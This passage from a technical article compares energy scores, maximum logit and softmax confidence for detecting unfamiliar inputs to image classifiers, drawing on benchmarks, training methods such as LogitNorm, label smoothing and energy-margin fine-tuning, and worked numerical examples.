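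Results can also vary between training runs of the same network. When Zhu and colleagues trained the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, the energy score's FPR95 averaged 72.8%, with a standard deviation of 13.8 points. Softmax confidence had almost the same average, 72.4%, but a standard deviation of only 0.9 points. Liu and colleagues had found the energy score clearly better on the same pair of datasets, at 35.6% against 48.5%. Because the energy score can vary this much between runs, its result on one trained network is weak evidence of its result on another.

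Zhu and colleagues found that the energy score's FPR95 was lower partway through training than at the end. In their CIFAR-10 example, detection was good after 60 of 100 passes through the data and later got worse, although classification accuracy kept improving. Benchmarks normally test the final network, so they may not show the best that either score can do.

### Does the type of network decide the result?

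Shijo and colleagues tested the scores on six ImageNet classifiers, with pretrained weights from a library called timm. The unfamiliar images came from iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O. By FPR95, each score was best on one of the three networks described earlier. The AUROCs favour softmax confidence more:

| Network | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
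|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 75.70% | 74.76% | 73.90% |
| MobileNetV3 | 77.64% | 83.17% | 83.61% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 81.87% | 79.06% | 75.96% |
| Vision Transformer | 85.85% | 83.21% | 81.38% |
| Swin Transformer | 83.68% | 83.56% | 82.18% |
| Eva | 87.98% | 87.58% | 86.92% |
| Average | 82.12% | 81.89% | 80.66% |

Softmax confidence has the highest AUROC on five of the six networks, even though ImageNet-O should put it at a disadvantage. The dataset consists of images chosen to provoke confident mistakes from ImageNet classifiers.

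The energy score has a lower FPR95 than softmax confidence on four networks, including the Vision Transformer (40.9% against 45.2%) and Eva (34.8% against 40.9%), but a higher one on ResNet-50d and EfficientNetV2. On the three transformer networks (Vision Transformer, Swin Transformer and Eva), the energy score accepts fewer unfamiliar images than softmax confidence at the usual threshold but has a lower AUROC, as it did for Textures on Liu and colleagues' network.

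These results seem to conflict with Zhang and colleagues', where the energy score was clearly better on far images for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50d is a variant of that network, but the pretrained weights and some of the unfamiliar images also differed, so it's unclear whether the architecture, the training or the images caused the reversal. Knowing that a classifier is a type of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet is therefore not enough to predict which score will be better.

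More accurate networks are not necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar images. Zhang and colleagues compared their ResNet-50, which classifies 76% of ImageNet images correctly, with two transformers that classify 81% to 82% correctly. The transformers had no clear advantage in detection, and some detection methods that worked well on the ResNet were much worse on the transformers.

### Energy score or maximum logit?

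The energy score and the maximum logit usually give similar results. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet and ImageNet-200, the two scores' AUROCs differed by at most 0.6 points, and the maximum logit had the higher AUROC in all four comparisons.

In Shijo and colleagues' tests, the maximum logit had a higher AUROC than the energy score on every network except MobileNetV3, and a lower FPR95 on every network except MobileNetV3 and Eva. The largest difference was on EfficientNetV2, where the FPR95 was 55.9% with the maximum logit and 63.7% with the energy score. A gap this large suggests that the network often spreads its probability over many classes.

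To test whether the smaller logits help, Shijo and colleagues put the logits at each rank on a common scale and combined the largest with the average of the other 999. They tried adding this average, so that high values counted as a sign of familiarity, and subtracting it, so that high values counted as a sign of unfamiliarity. Subtracting worked better on ResNet-50d, and adding worked better on MobileNetV3. This matches the results for softmax confidence and the energy score on the same two networks.

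They then chose the sign for each rank separately. This required examples of unfamiliar inputs, so they made artificial ones by blending pairs of training photographs and by generating random feature vectors that would be improbable for real photographs. At each rank, they compared the average logit for the training photographs with the average for the artificial inputs, and used a plus sign if the training average was higher and a minus sign if it was lower. This improved detection on all six networks.

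The final method, ATLI, uses the largest logit and the 100 other logit ranks that best separate artificial inputs from training images. It averaged 86.9% AUROC and 47.8% FPR95, compared with 81.9% and 54.5% for the maximum logit. The smaller logits therefore contain useful information that neither the energy score nor softmax confidence uses well. ATLI needs to be set up again for each network, although setup with 1,000 training images gave almost the same average results as with 100,000. Without this setup, the maximum logit is a safer default than the energy score for ImageNet classifiers, but its average advantage is only about 1 point of AUROC and 2 points of FPR95.

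### Medical images

A detector that works on photographs of everyday objects may not work in a specialised field. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 methods on three medical tasks, using 14 datasets. None of the methods required retraining the classifier.

In the MIDOG task, the classifier separates dividing cells, cells that look like them, and other tissue. The near images show other types of cancer, sometimes from dogs, and the far images show cervical and breast cells prepared with different stains. In PhaKIR, the classifier identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. The near images come from other abdominal operations with different instruments, and the far images show bowel polyps and eye surgery. In OASIS-3, the classifier separates brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. The near images include scans with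 strokes or tumours, and the far images are scans of the heart and abdomen. These are the AUROCs:

| Task | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | Near | 55.90% | 56.58% | 56.85% |
| MIDOG | Far | 80.91% | 82.98% | 84.45% |
| PhaKIR | Near | 50.16% | 40.17% | 40.18% |
| PhaKIR | Far | 32.51% | 34.33% | 34.34% |
| OASIS-3 | Near | 53.50% | 49.47% | 49.39% |
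| OASIS-3 | Far | 78.45% | 69.73% | 69.65% |

On near images, softmax confidence, the energy score and the maximum logit all perform close to guessing or worse. Averaged over the three tasks, softmax confidence accepts 91.7% of these unfamiliar images as familiar, and the energy score accepts 92.3% (near FPR95). By average near AUROC, softmax confidence ranked 17th of the 24 methods, the energy score 22nd and the maximum logit 23rd.

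The energy score has its usual advantage on far images in MIDOG and a slight one in PhaKIR. But the PhaKIR AUROCs are only about 34%, so in most pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image, the detector rates the unfamiliar one as more familiar. In OASIS-3, the energy score is almost 9 points worse than softmax confidence on far images.

OASIS-3 provides an unusually clean test of the mean logit's effect, because its classifier has only two classes. If the logits are a and b, the energy score is

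S(x) = (a + b)/2 + log(2 cosh((a − b)/2))

The first term is the mean logit. Like softmax confidence, the second depends only on the size of the gap between the logits and increases with it. If the mean logit were the same for every scan, the energy score and softmax confidence would rank the scans identically and have the same AUROC. The differences of 4.1 points on near images and 8.8 points on far images must therefore come from the mean logit, which made detection worse. Rounding is unlikely to explain them, because softmax confidence with a fitted temperature had exactly the same AUROCs as plain softmax confidence.

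The mean logit may vary more in this network because it has only two classes. The average of two random starting rows is typically about 71% as long as a single row, compared with about 10% for 100 rows. Training does not change this average, apart from any weight decay, because the gradients for the two rows are equal and opposite. This is true even with Adam, which Gutbrod and colleagues used here. Subtracting the mean logit would remove this effect, but would at best make the energy score as good as softmax confidence on this task.

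Methods that examine the feature vector directly did much better. The Mahalanobis distance had an average near AUROC of 78.6%, and ViM, which combines features with the energy score, reached 80.7%. In Zhang and colleagues' test on ImageNet, however, the Mahalanobis distance had a near AUROC of only 55.4%, about 20 points below both softmax confidence and the energy score. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that a good result on natural images is a poor guide to choosing a method for medical images.

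The two benchmarks also differ in what a detector should reject. Gutbrod and colleagues want it to flag scans from a different scanner or surgical images obscured by smoke, even when the classes are the same. Softmax confidence and the energy score did this poorly, with AUROCs between 32% and 54%. Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector should accept a blurred photograph of a dog because it still shows a dog. When they counted blurred, restyled and otherwise altered images as familiar, the near AUROC of most methods on ImageNet fell by more than 10 points.

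### Diseased apple leaves

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested the scores on a practical agricultural task. The classifier, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, sorts photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies for the five classes, was 93.4%. Shah then showed it cars, textures and flowers:

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence, AUROC | Energy score, AUROC | Softmax confidence, FPR95 | Energy score, FPR95 |
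|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 48.2% | 51.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Textures | 77.5% | 77.7% | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| Flowers | 41.5% | 40.4% | 100.0% | 99.6% |

These numbers don't support Shah's description of the energy score as a meaningful improvement. The largest gain, 3.4 points on cars, only raises the AUROC from just below chance to just above it. At the usual threshold, both detectors would accept nearly every car and flower. Cars were almost as difficult as flowers, although a person would find cars far easier than flowers to tell apart from leaves.

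For flowers, Shah's results table gives softmax confidence an AUROC of 41.5%, but the text gives 58%. The two figures add up to almost 100%, as they would if one calculation had reversed the sign of the score. Even at 58%, softmax confidence would be a poor detector.

The network's features separated flowers from leaves much better than its logits did. Shah scored each image by how far its feature vector was from those of its five nearest training images. This score gave an AUROC of 81% for flowers, without any change to the classifier.

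## When does free energy mislead?

The energy score misleads when something other than familiarity sets the level of the logits. As described earlier, many networks give higher and higher scores as inputs move further from the data, and some pretrained ImageNet classifiers give unfamiliar images longer feature vectors than familiar ones. The training method, the type of model, the geometry of the last layer and the number of examples per class can also cause this problem. Several of these factors affect softmax confidence too, so it isn't always more reliable than the energy score in these cases.

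### Logit normalisation

A network can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by enlarging its logits, even after it classifies every training example correctly. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured the length of its logit vector (the square root of the sum of the squared logits). The length grew during training for both CIFAR-10 photographs and unfamiliar house numbers from SVHN. In the trained network, it averaged 12.80 for the photographs and 10.91 for the house numbers.

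Their alternative loss, LogitNorm, divides the logits by this length before applying softmax:

loss = −log [exp(f_y/(τ‖f‖)) / Σ_k exp(f_k/(τ‖f‖))]

Here τ is a small constant, 0.04 for CIFAR-10. Doubling every logit also doubles ‖f‖, so the loss stays the same. The network can reduce the loss only by changing the logits' relative sizes. After training, Wei and colleagues compute softmax confidence from the logits without dividing them.

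Removing the reward for large logits might be expected to ruin the energy score. Instead, both scores improved, but softmax confidence improved more. These are averages over six sets of unfamiliar images, for ordinary training and then LogitNorm:

| Training data | Measure | Softmax confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 49.5% → 15.7% | 26.8% → 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 91.6% → 96.9% | 93.1% → 96.1% |
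| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 79.8% → 58.4% | 70.9% → 65.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 75.1% → 85.8% | 81.5% → 84.8% |

The energy score is better in all four comparisons with ordinary training, and softmax confidence is better in all four with LogitNorm.

The lengths of the logit vectors may explain this. With LogitNorm they averaged 1.48 for the photographs and 0.49 for the house numbers, a ratio of 3 instead of 1.2. At these lengths softmax confidence is far from saturated, so it also responds to the level of the logits. If the mean logit is zero and all logits except the largest are equal, a length of 1.48 gives a confidence of 35% and a length of 0.49 gives 16%.

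At T = 1, the energy scores are 2.47 and 2.32. Most of each score is the constant log 10 = 2.30, and adding 0.2 to all of the second input's logits would reverse the order. At T = 0.1, the scores are 1.40 and 0.47, so reversing the order would require adding more than 0.9. This fits Wei and colleagues' use of T = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100 to compute energy scores after training with LogitNorm. The usual advice to leave T at 1 assumes the large logits that ordinary training produces.

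Shortening the logit vectors does not by itself improve detection. When Wei and colleagues kept the ordinary loss and added a penalty on the vector's length, ‖f‖, the average length fell to 1.90 for photographs and 1.74 for house numbers, but the AUROC of softmax confidence also fell, from 91.6% to 73.3%.

In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that LogitNorm concentrates the feature vectors in a few directions, which discards information that other detectors use. Their version, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the feature vector's average distance to the boundaries between the predicted class and each of the other classes. The distance to each boundary is the gap between the two classes' logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. If we ignore the biases, lengthening the feature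 vector leaves the loss unchanged, as in LogitNorm. Lengthening the weight vectors still lowers the loss, so their length plays the role of LogitNorm's constant τ, which may be why ELogitNorm doesn't need one.

Ding and colleagues used the same benchmark as Zhang and colleagues. These are the AUROCs of softmax confidence:

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
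|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3% | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet | Near | 76.0% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| ImageNet | Far | 85.2% | 91.5% | 93.2% |

On far images, softmax confidence after training with LogitNorm or ELogitNorm beats the energy score that Zhang and colleagues measured after ordinary training. It does so on all four datasets, by 1.8 to 5.5 points with LogitNorm and 2.7 to 5.5 with ELogitNorm. Someone who can retrain a classifier may therefore gain more from changing the loss than from changing the score. On near images, LogitNorm helps only on CIFAR-10.

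Ding and colleagues do not report the plain energy score. The closest substitute is SCALE, which rescales the features and normally computes the energy score from them. On ImageNet-200, ELogitNorm raised SCALE's far AUROC from 94.0% to 95.2% but lowered its near AUROC from 84.8% to 80.8%, a much larger drop than for softmax confidence.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class from 100% to 1 − α + α/K and raises the target for every other class from 0 to α/K, where K is the number of classes and α is the amount of smoothing. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 91% and 1%.

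This gives the logits an optimal size. To match the targets, the correct logit must exceed the others by log(91/1) = 4.5. If the mean logit is zero, the correct logit is 4.06 and the energy score is 4.15. Larger logits increase the loss, whereas an ordinary network with ten classes can keep reducing its loss by raising the correct logit past 10. The energy scores of familiar inputs therefore cluster near 4.15 as the network fits them better. The loss sets no such limit for unfamiliar inputs.

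*Well-classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports an average energy of −4 for handwritten digits after cross-entropy training with label smoothing, close to the value calculated for α = 0.1. It also tests a loss that gives extra reward to examples the network already classifies well. With this loss, the average energy was −12.6 despite the smoothing, and the FPR95 for images of clothing fell from 8.10% to 0.95%. This suggests that label smoothing's limit on the logits was harming detection. LogitNorm also restrains the logits but doesn't give them a preferred size, which may be why it leaves a larger relative difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

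Smoothing also acts unevenly. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, show that it suppresses the largest logit most when the prediction is likely to be correct. Let q be the true probability that the predicted class is right. Comparing the derivatives of the two losses gives the extra downward push on that class's logit:

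extra push = α(q − 1/K)

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the downward push is 0.09 if the prediction is certain to be right and 0.04 if it has an even chance of being right. Xia and colleagues studied mistakes on familiar inputs, so their experiments don't show what happens to unfamiliar ones. A similar effect is plausible because an unfamiliar input shares fewer features with the training examples, so less of the downward push should carry over to its logits.

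Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, trained WideResNets on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different amounts of label smoothing and measured detection directly. Any amount of smoothing lowered the AUROC, and more smoothing lowered it further. They compare smoothing with outlier exposure, which trains a network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for unfamiliar images. Label smoothing trains a weaker form of the same response to familiar images, which makes them harder to separate from unfamiliar ones.

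Their other experiment shows that soft targets are not harmful in themselves. They first trained a "teacher" network with outlier exposure, then trained "student" networks on familiar images only, using the teacher's probabilities as part of the targets. On handwritten digits, the teacher's AUROC was 84%, and two students reached 91% and 93%. How the targets divide probability among the wrong classes therefore matters, and label smoothing divides it evenly whatever the image looks like.

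Lee and Cheon don't name the score they used, and these experiments don't show whether smoothing hurts the energy score more than softmax confidence. Xia and colleagues note that label smoothing is so common in ImageNet training that papers often don't mention it, and they give the EfficientNetV2 paper as an example. Shijo and colleagues tested six networks, and the energy score's AUROC fell furthest behind softmax confidence's on EfficientNetV2, by 5.9 points. Smoothing may be one reason why the better score varies between networks. Training the same architecture with and without smoothing would test this.

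### A penalty on log Z

Papers often describe the z-loss, the λS(x)² term that some developers of language models add to the cross-entropy loss, as a penalty on log Z. In this context Z is the softmax denominator for one input, so log Z is the energy score itself. (It is not the total over all possible inputs that turns exp S(x) into a density.)

The network can reduce this penalty to zero without changing any probability by subtracting S(x) from every logit. For the cat image, the logits (5, 2, 1) become (−0.07, −3.07, −4.07), which are the logarithms of the three probabilities. The energy score falls from 5.07 to 0.

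If training reached this state for all familiar inputs, they would all score 0, however clearly they belonged to a class, and the detector's threshold would also be close to 0. The detector would reject an unfamiliar input that scored −0.5, but one that scored 0.5 would rank above every familiar input. Distance from 0 in either direction could therefore be a better warning sign than a low score. The maximum logit of a familiar input would equal the logarithm of its softmax confidence, so the two would rank familiar inputs identically.

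These predictions come from the formula, not from experiments. The multiplier λ is usually small, and a real network may keep S(x) only roughly at zero. Wei and colleagues' penalty on ‖f‖ is the closest measured case, but shortening the logit vector also shrinks the gaps between logits, whereas shifting all the logits equally can satisfy the z-loss. The z-loss should therefore harm softmax confidence less than it harms the energy score.

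### Models that compare images with text

An image-text model such as CLIP uses one network to turn images into vectors and another to do the same for captions. To use the model as a classifier, we write a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and choose the class whose caption vector is closest to the image vector. Each class's logit is the cosine of the angle between its caption vector and the image vector, multiplied by a constant.

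When a classifier computes its logits from the cosine similarity between an image vector and caption vectors, the feature norm can't make the logits larger, because cosine similarity ignores vector length. The logits depend only on how closely the image vector's direction matches those of the captions. An image can be fairly close to all the captions without fitting any one of them well, and rewording the captions can change its free-energy score.

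In an invented example with three captions and a scale of 100, a familiar photograph has cosines of 0.28, 0.20 and 0.18, and an unfamiliar image has cosines of 0.29, 0.285 and 0.28.

| Image | Logits | Energy score | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (28, 20, 18) | 28.00 | 99.96% |
| Unfamiliar | (29, 28.5, 28) | 29.68 | 50.6% |

The energy score ranks this pair incorrectly because the unfamiliar image is slightly closer to every caption. Softmax confidence is unaffected by this shared closeness and ranks the pair correctly. If the unfamiliar image were far from all the captions but a little closer to one of them, the energy score would work better.

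In models that match images to captions, removing the scale has the same effect as a high temperature. The energy score then measures little more than how close an image is to the captions on average, while softmax confidence measures how much closer it is to the best caption than to the average one. The argument for preferring energy in an ordinary classifier depends on how cross-entropy training enlarges logits, so it doesn't apply to these models.

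### Blind spots in the last layer

Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024), in *FEVER-OOD*, point out that two inputs can have different feature vectors but the same free energy. Take a last layer with three features, two classes and no biases:

cat logit = h_1 + h_3
dog logit = h_2 + h_3

| Input | Features | Logits | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1, 1) | (5, 2) | 5.05 |
| B | (5, 2, 0) | (5, 2) | 5.05 |
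| C | (3, 0, 2) | (5, 2) | 5.05 |

B's features differ from A's by (1, 1, −1), and C's differ from A's by (−1, −1, 1). Adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to the features leaves both logits unchanged because the changes cancel within each logit. Such directions form the layer's null space. Any layer with more features than classes has one. For example, a ResNet-18 with 512 features and ten classes has a null space of at least 502 dimensions.

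If familiar inputs resemble A but never B, a detector that uses the features could reject B. The energy score, softmax confidence and the maximum logit can't distinguish A from B, because both have the same logits. This helps explain how feature-based methods could do so much better than logit-based ones on the medical images and apple leaves.

Some directions outside the null space still affect the logits only weakly. Moving the feature vector a distance d perpendicular to the null space moves the logit vector by at least d × σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of the weight matrix. In the example, σ_min is 1 and the largest singular value is 1.73. Isaac-Medina and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs lying in the weakest direction will have energies close to those of familiar ones.

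They try two main remedies. One inserts an additional linear layer before the last, so that the last layer receives fewer features. The other adds λ/σ_min to the loss, which encourages the network to strengthen the weakest direction. They apply both to methods that already train on artificial outliers. One of these, VOS, creates outliers in the feature space, in regions where familiar inputs are rare. With VOS and a CIFAR-10 network that originally had 128 features, the average FPR95 was:

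| Features entering the last layer | Null-space dimensions | FPR95 | FPR95 with the σ_min term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (original) | 118 | 33.3% | 29.2% |
| 96 | 86 | 29.9% | 25.5% |
| 64 | 54 | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| 32 | 22 | 35.7% | 31.2% |
| 10 | 0 | 37.2% | 36.0% |

Removing all of the null space gave the worst result, though it should have helped most if the null space were the main problem. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suggest that ten features are too few for VOS to create useful outliers. Removing the null space didn't help VOS on CIFAR-100 either, where the FPR95 rose from 72.4% to 73.0%. It did help another method, Dream-OOD, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the FPR95 fell from 40.0% to 35.6%.

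The first remedy also faces a mathematical objection, because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single linear layer. With ten classes, the combined layer still ignores at least 118 of the 128 original feature dimensions, so the inserted layer only moves the loss of information to an earlier step. Any benefit must come from how the change affects training, for example by giving VOS a smaller space in which to place its outliers.

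The σ_min term lowered the FPR95 in every row of the table, but it may not work for the reason given. When a layer has at least as many features as classes,

σ_min ≤ √K × length of the mean weight vector

Ordinary training tends to leave the mean weight vector short, which keeps the mean logit nearly constant. Raising σ_min far enough requires a longer mean weight vector, which lets all the logits rise or fall together. The energy score could then gain information from this shared change, which softmax discards. Measuring the mean logits with and without the term that raises σ_min would show whether this happens.

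Even if a layer had no null space, the energy score would miss some differences between inputs, because different sets of logits can have the same score. For input A, the score barely changes if the cat logit falls by 0.05 and the dog logit rises by 1.

The size of the improvements is uncertain. Isaac-Medina and colleagues trained each network with one random seed and tabulated results for the best of several strengths of the added term. Zhu and colleagues found that the energy score can vary by many points between training runs, so differences of 3 or 4 points could be partly due to chance. On the ImageNet subset, using the σ_min term without the inserted layer raised the FPR95 from 40.0% to 65.9%. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suspect that the term disrupted a last layer they had already trained.

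### Inputs altered to look familiar

Someone who wants an unfamiliar input to pass as familiar can search for one with a high energy score. The score can be computed for any image and changes mostly smoothly with the pixels, so an optimiser can raise it. JEM does this during training when it turns random noise into images with high energy scores.

Free energy also has blind spots, because an input can have very different features from any familiar one and still produce ordinary logits. Isaac-Medina and colleagues note that their analysis could be used to attack a detector. Softmax confidence depends on the same logits and offers no evident protection.

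An AUROC computed on photographs from another dataset measures how well the detector handles inputs that nobody designed to fool it. It does not estimate how often the detector would fail to flag deliberately altered inputs. A system that faces such inputs needs a separate test, and the result would depend on what the attacker knows about the network and how much they can alter each input.

### Rare classes

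Free energy can mislead when a familiar input belongs to a class with few training examples. Akhavan Attar and colleagues trained classifiers on versions of CIFAR-100 in which the number of examples falls steadily from one class to the next. In one version the drop is about 3% per class, so the most common class has about 19 times as many examples as the rarest. On test images, the rare classes had lower energy scores than the common ones. A network trained on equal numbers of examples per class gave all groups of classes similar scores.

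A classifier has a good reason to behave this way. Suppose that it learns two classes, one 19.5 times as common as the other, and that the content of each image favours its correct class by a factor of 403. The ideal classifier also takes the frequencies into account:

| Image | Odds for the correct class | Energy score if the mean logit is zero | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common class | 403 × 19.5 = 7,859 to 1 | 4.49 | 99.99% |
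| Rare class | 403 / 19.5 = 20.7 to 1 | 1.56 | 95.4% |

Both images fit their classes equally well, but the one from the rare class scores lower on both measures. A real network may also learn fewer features for a rare class, which would lower that class's logits further.

Akhavan Attar and colleagues state the pattern as a theorem (Theorem 3.1), in which the average energy score is higher for a more common class than for a rarer one. The theorem assumes that the training classes are unequal in size, that the test set is balanced, and that the two classes have "comparable intrinsic complexity", a term it doesn't define. These assumptions are not sufficient, because shifting all the logits of images that resemble the rare class by the same large enough amount would reverse the order without changing the training loss. The theorem needs a further condition, such as a nearly constant mean logit.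 The measured scores are better evidence that networks trained in the usual way tend to show this pattern.

A detector's overall false-alarm rate can hide how often it rejects familiar inputs from rare classes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 held-out familiar inputs belong to rare classes, and the threshold rejects the 50 inputs with the lowest scores. If all 50 come from the rare classes, the detector rejects half of the rare inputs and none of the others, although its overall rejection rate is the intended 5%. A medical system could therefore reject patients with rare conditions more often than other patients.

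The same tendency can be useful in prediction sets. A lower energy score enlarges the set for an image, so the set is more likely to include a rare label that the network ranked low. Akhavan Attar and colleagues tested this on a mildly unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, in which the rarest class has about 60% as many examples as the most common. They required the sets to contain the true label 99% of the time. Weighting a standard method by the energy score reduced its average set size from 45.1 labels to 34.8. With balanced training, the reduction was smaller, from 25.8 to 22.9.

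A detector could use a separate threshold for each predicted class, so that it compares an image classified as a rare disease only with other images classified that way. But a rare class may have too few held-out examples to set a threshold reliably, and a lower threshold also lets through more of the unfamiliar inputs that the network assigns to that class.

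## Can the energy gap be widened?

In an ordinary classifier, the gap in energy score between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is a by-product of learning the classes. A developer can widen the gap by training the network to do so, usually with examples of unfamiliar inputs, or by changing how the network computes its score, which doesn't require such examples.

### Fine-tuning with energy margins

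Liu and colleagues take a trained classifier and fine-tune it, which means training it briefly with a new loss. Each step uses 128 labelled familiar images and 256 unlabelled outliers. The outliers come from a large, varied collection of images and stand in for whatever unfamiliar inputs may arrive later. The loss is

cross-entropy + λ × [average of max(0, F(x) − m_in)² + average of max(0, m_out − F(x))²]

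The cross-entropy and the first average cover the familiar images, and the second average covers the outliers. A familiar image adds a penalty only if its free energy is above the margin m_in, and an outlier only if its free energy is below m_out. Each penalty is a squared hinge, so it grows with the square of the distance past the margin. The weight λ is 0.1.

For CIFAR-10, the best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. The loss therefore penalises familiar images with energy scores below 23 and outliers with energy scores above 5. For the photograph and the house number from earlier, the penalties before fine-tuning would be:

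| Input | Treated as | Energy score | Penalty | Penalty times λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Familiar | 11.19 | (23 − 11.19)² = 139.5 | 13.9 |
| House number | Outlier | 7.11 | (7.11 − 5)² = 4.5 | 0.45 |

The second row is an illustration, because Liu and colleagues did not use house numbers as training outliers. The network already classifies the photograph with almost 100% confidence, so its cross-entropy loss is close to zero and nearly all of the gradient on its logits comes from the energy penalty.

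The paper's main text appears to swap the two margins. It lists values from −3 to −7 for m_in and from −15 to −27 for m_out, whereas the *Supplementary Material* gives m_in and m_out as −23 and −5 respectively for CIFAR-10, and −27 and −5 for CIFAR-100. If someone copied the swapped values and used m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, the loss would not penalize either image in the table, or any other input with an energy score between 5 and 23.

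Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin on the difference between the two energies. The difference could be stable even though the energies themselves were not, so the researchers preferred two fixed margins. They chose the margins that gave the lowest FPR95 on a validation set. Fine-tuning for ten passes through the data took about six minutes on one graphics processor.

### Comparison with Outlier Exposure

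Outlier Exposure uses the same kind of data but trains the classifier to give outliers equal softmax probabilities, without constraining the level of their logits. An outlier with ten logits of 20 would fully meet this objective and still have an energy score of 22.3. Energy fine-tuning constrains the energy score instead and leaves the softmax probabilities free. An outlier with an energy score of 5 incurs no penalty, but if its mean logit is zero, nine of its ten logits are equal and the tenth is higher, its softmax confidence is still about 96.5%.

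Liu and colleagues fine-tuned WideResNets both ways, using outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the internet, after removing the images that also appear in CIFAR. They scored the Outlier Exposure networks by softmax confidence. These are averages over six sets of unfamiliar images:

| Training data | Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
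| CIFAR-10 | Energy score, no fine-tuning | 33.01% | 91.88% | 5.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 8.53% | 98.30% | 5.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy fine-tuning | 3.32% | 98.92% | 4.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy score, no fine-tuning | 73.60% | 79.56% | 24.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 58.10% | 85.19% | 24.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy fine-tuning | 47.55% | 88.46% | 24.58% |

Energy fine-tuning gave the best detection on both datasets and barely affected classification. (The paper's text gives its CIFAR-10 error as 4.98% instead of 4.87%.) But using outliers made more difference than the choice between the two losses. More than half of the advantage over Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100 comes from one set, the SVHN house numbers. The FPR95 on that set was 29.0% with energy fine-tuning and 65.9% with Outlier Exposure. Over the other five sets, the advantage averages 5.3 points. Liu and colleagues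 fine-tuned each network only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### What the fine-tuned score measures

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what the energy score would be if fine-tuning succeeded perfectly. Suppose an image could have come from either the familiar data or the outliers, and let p be the probability that it is familiar. With the CIFAR-10 margins, an energy score S between 5 and 23 has an expected penalty of

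p(23 − S)² + (1 − p)(S − 5)²

A low score is costly if the image is familiar, and a high score is costly if it is an outlier. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

S = 5 + 18p

If p is the probability that an image is familiar, its ideal score is p(m_out − m_in) − m_out. With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, the ideal score is 23 for an image that is certain to be familiar, 14 for one that is equally likely to be familiar or an outlier, and 5 for a certain outlier.

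This compromise need not reduce accuracy, because adding the same constant to all of an image's logits can give it the ideal energy score without changing its class probabilities. Cross-entropy does not depend on this constant, so the energy penalties determine it.

The ideal score rises in a straight line with p, so it ranks inputs exactly as a two-way discriminator would, that is, a classifier trained only to separate familiar images from outliers. If the loss gives the two groups equal weight, then

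p = familiar density / (familiar density + outlier density)

An image three times as common among the familiar data as among the outliers has p = 0.75 and an ideal score of 18.5. This score is close to the comparison of two densities that Li and colleagues say a detector needs, but it uses the developer's chosen outliers in place of the unfamiliar inputs that will actually arrive. The same image would have a different ideal score with a different collection of outliers.

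For Outlier Exposure, the ideal softmax confidence is

1/K + p × (largest class probability − 1/K)

where the class probability is the one for a familiar image. This score mixes the discriminator with the classifier's own certainty, which can help or hurt. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of sorting photographs of one-euro coins by country. One side of the coin is the same for every country, so a classifier can only assign each country a probability of 1/K when it sees that side. If the outliers are poker chips, Outlier Exposure trains the network to give them the same probabilities, and the confidence score cannot tell these coins from the chips. An energy-tuned network could.

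### How much the choice of outliers matters

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it after other researchers found offensive pictures in it. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore used OpenImages, a collection of nearly nine million photographs, as the source of outliers for their main experiments. These are the FPR95 values for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The discriminator shares its layers with a classifier, and the first column uses softmax confidence:

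| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure | Energy fine-tuning | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages, new photographs | 63.7% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| CelebA (faces) | 76.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
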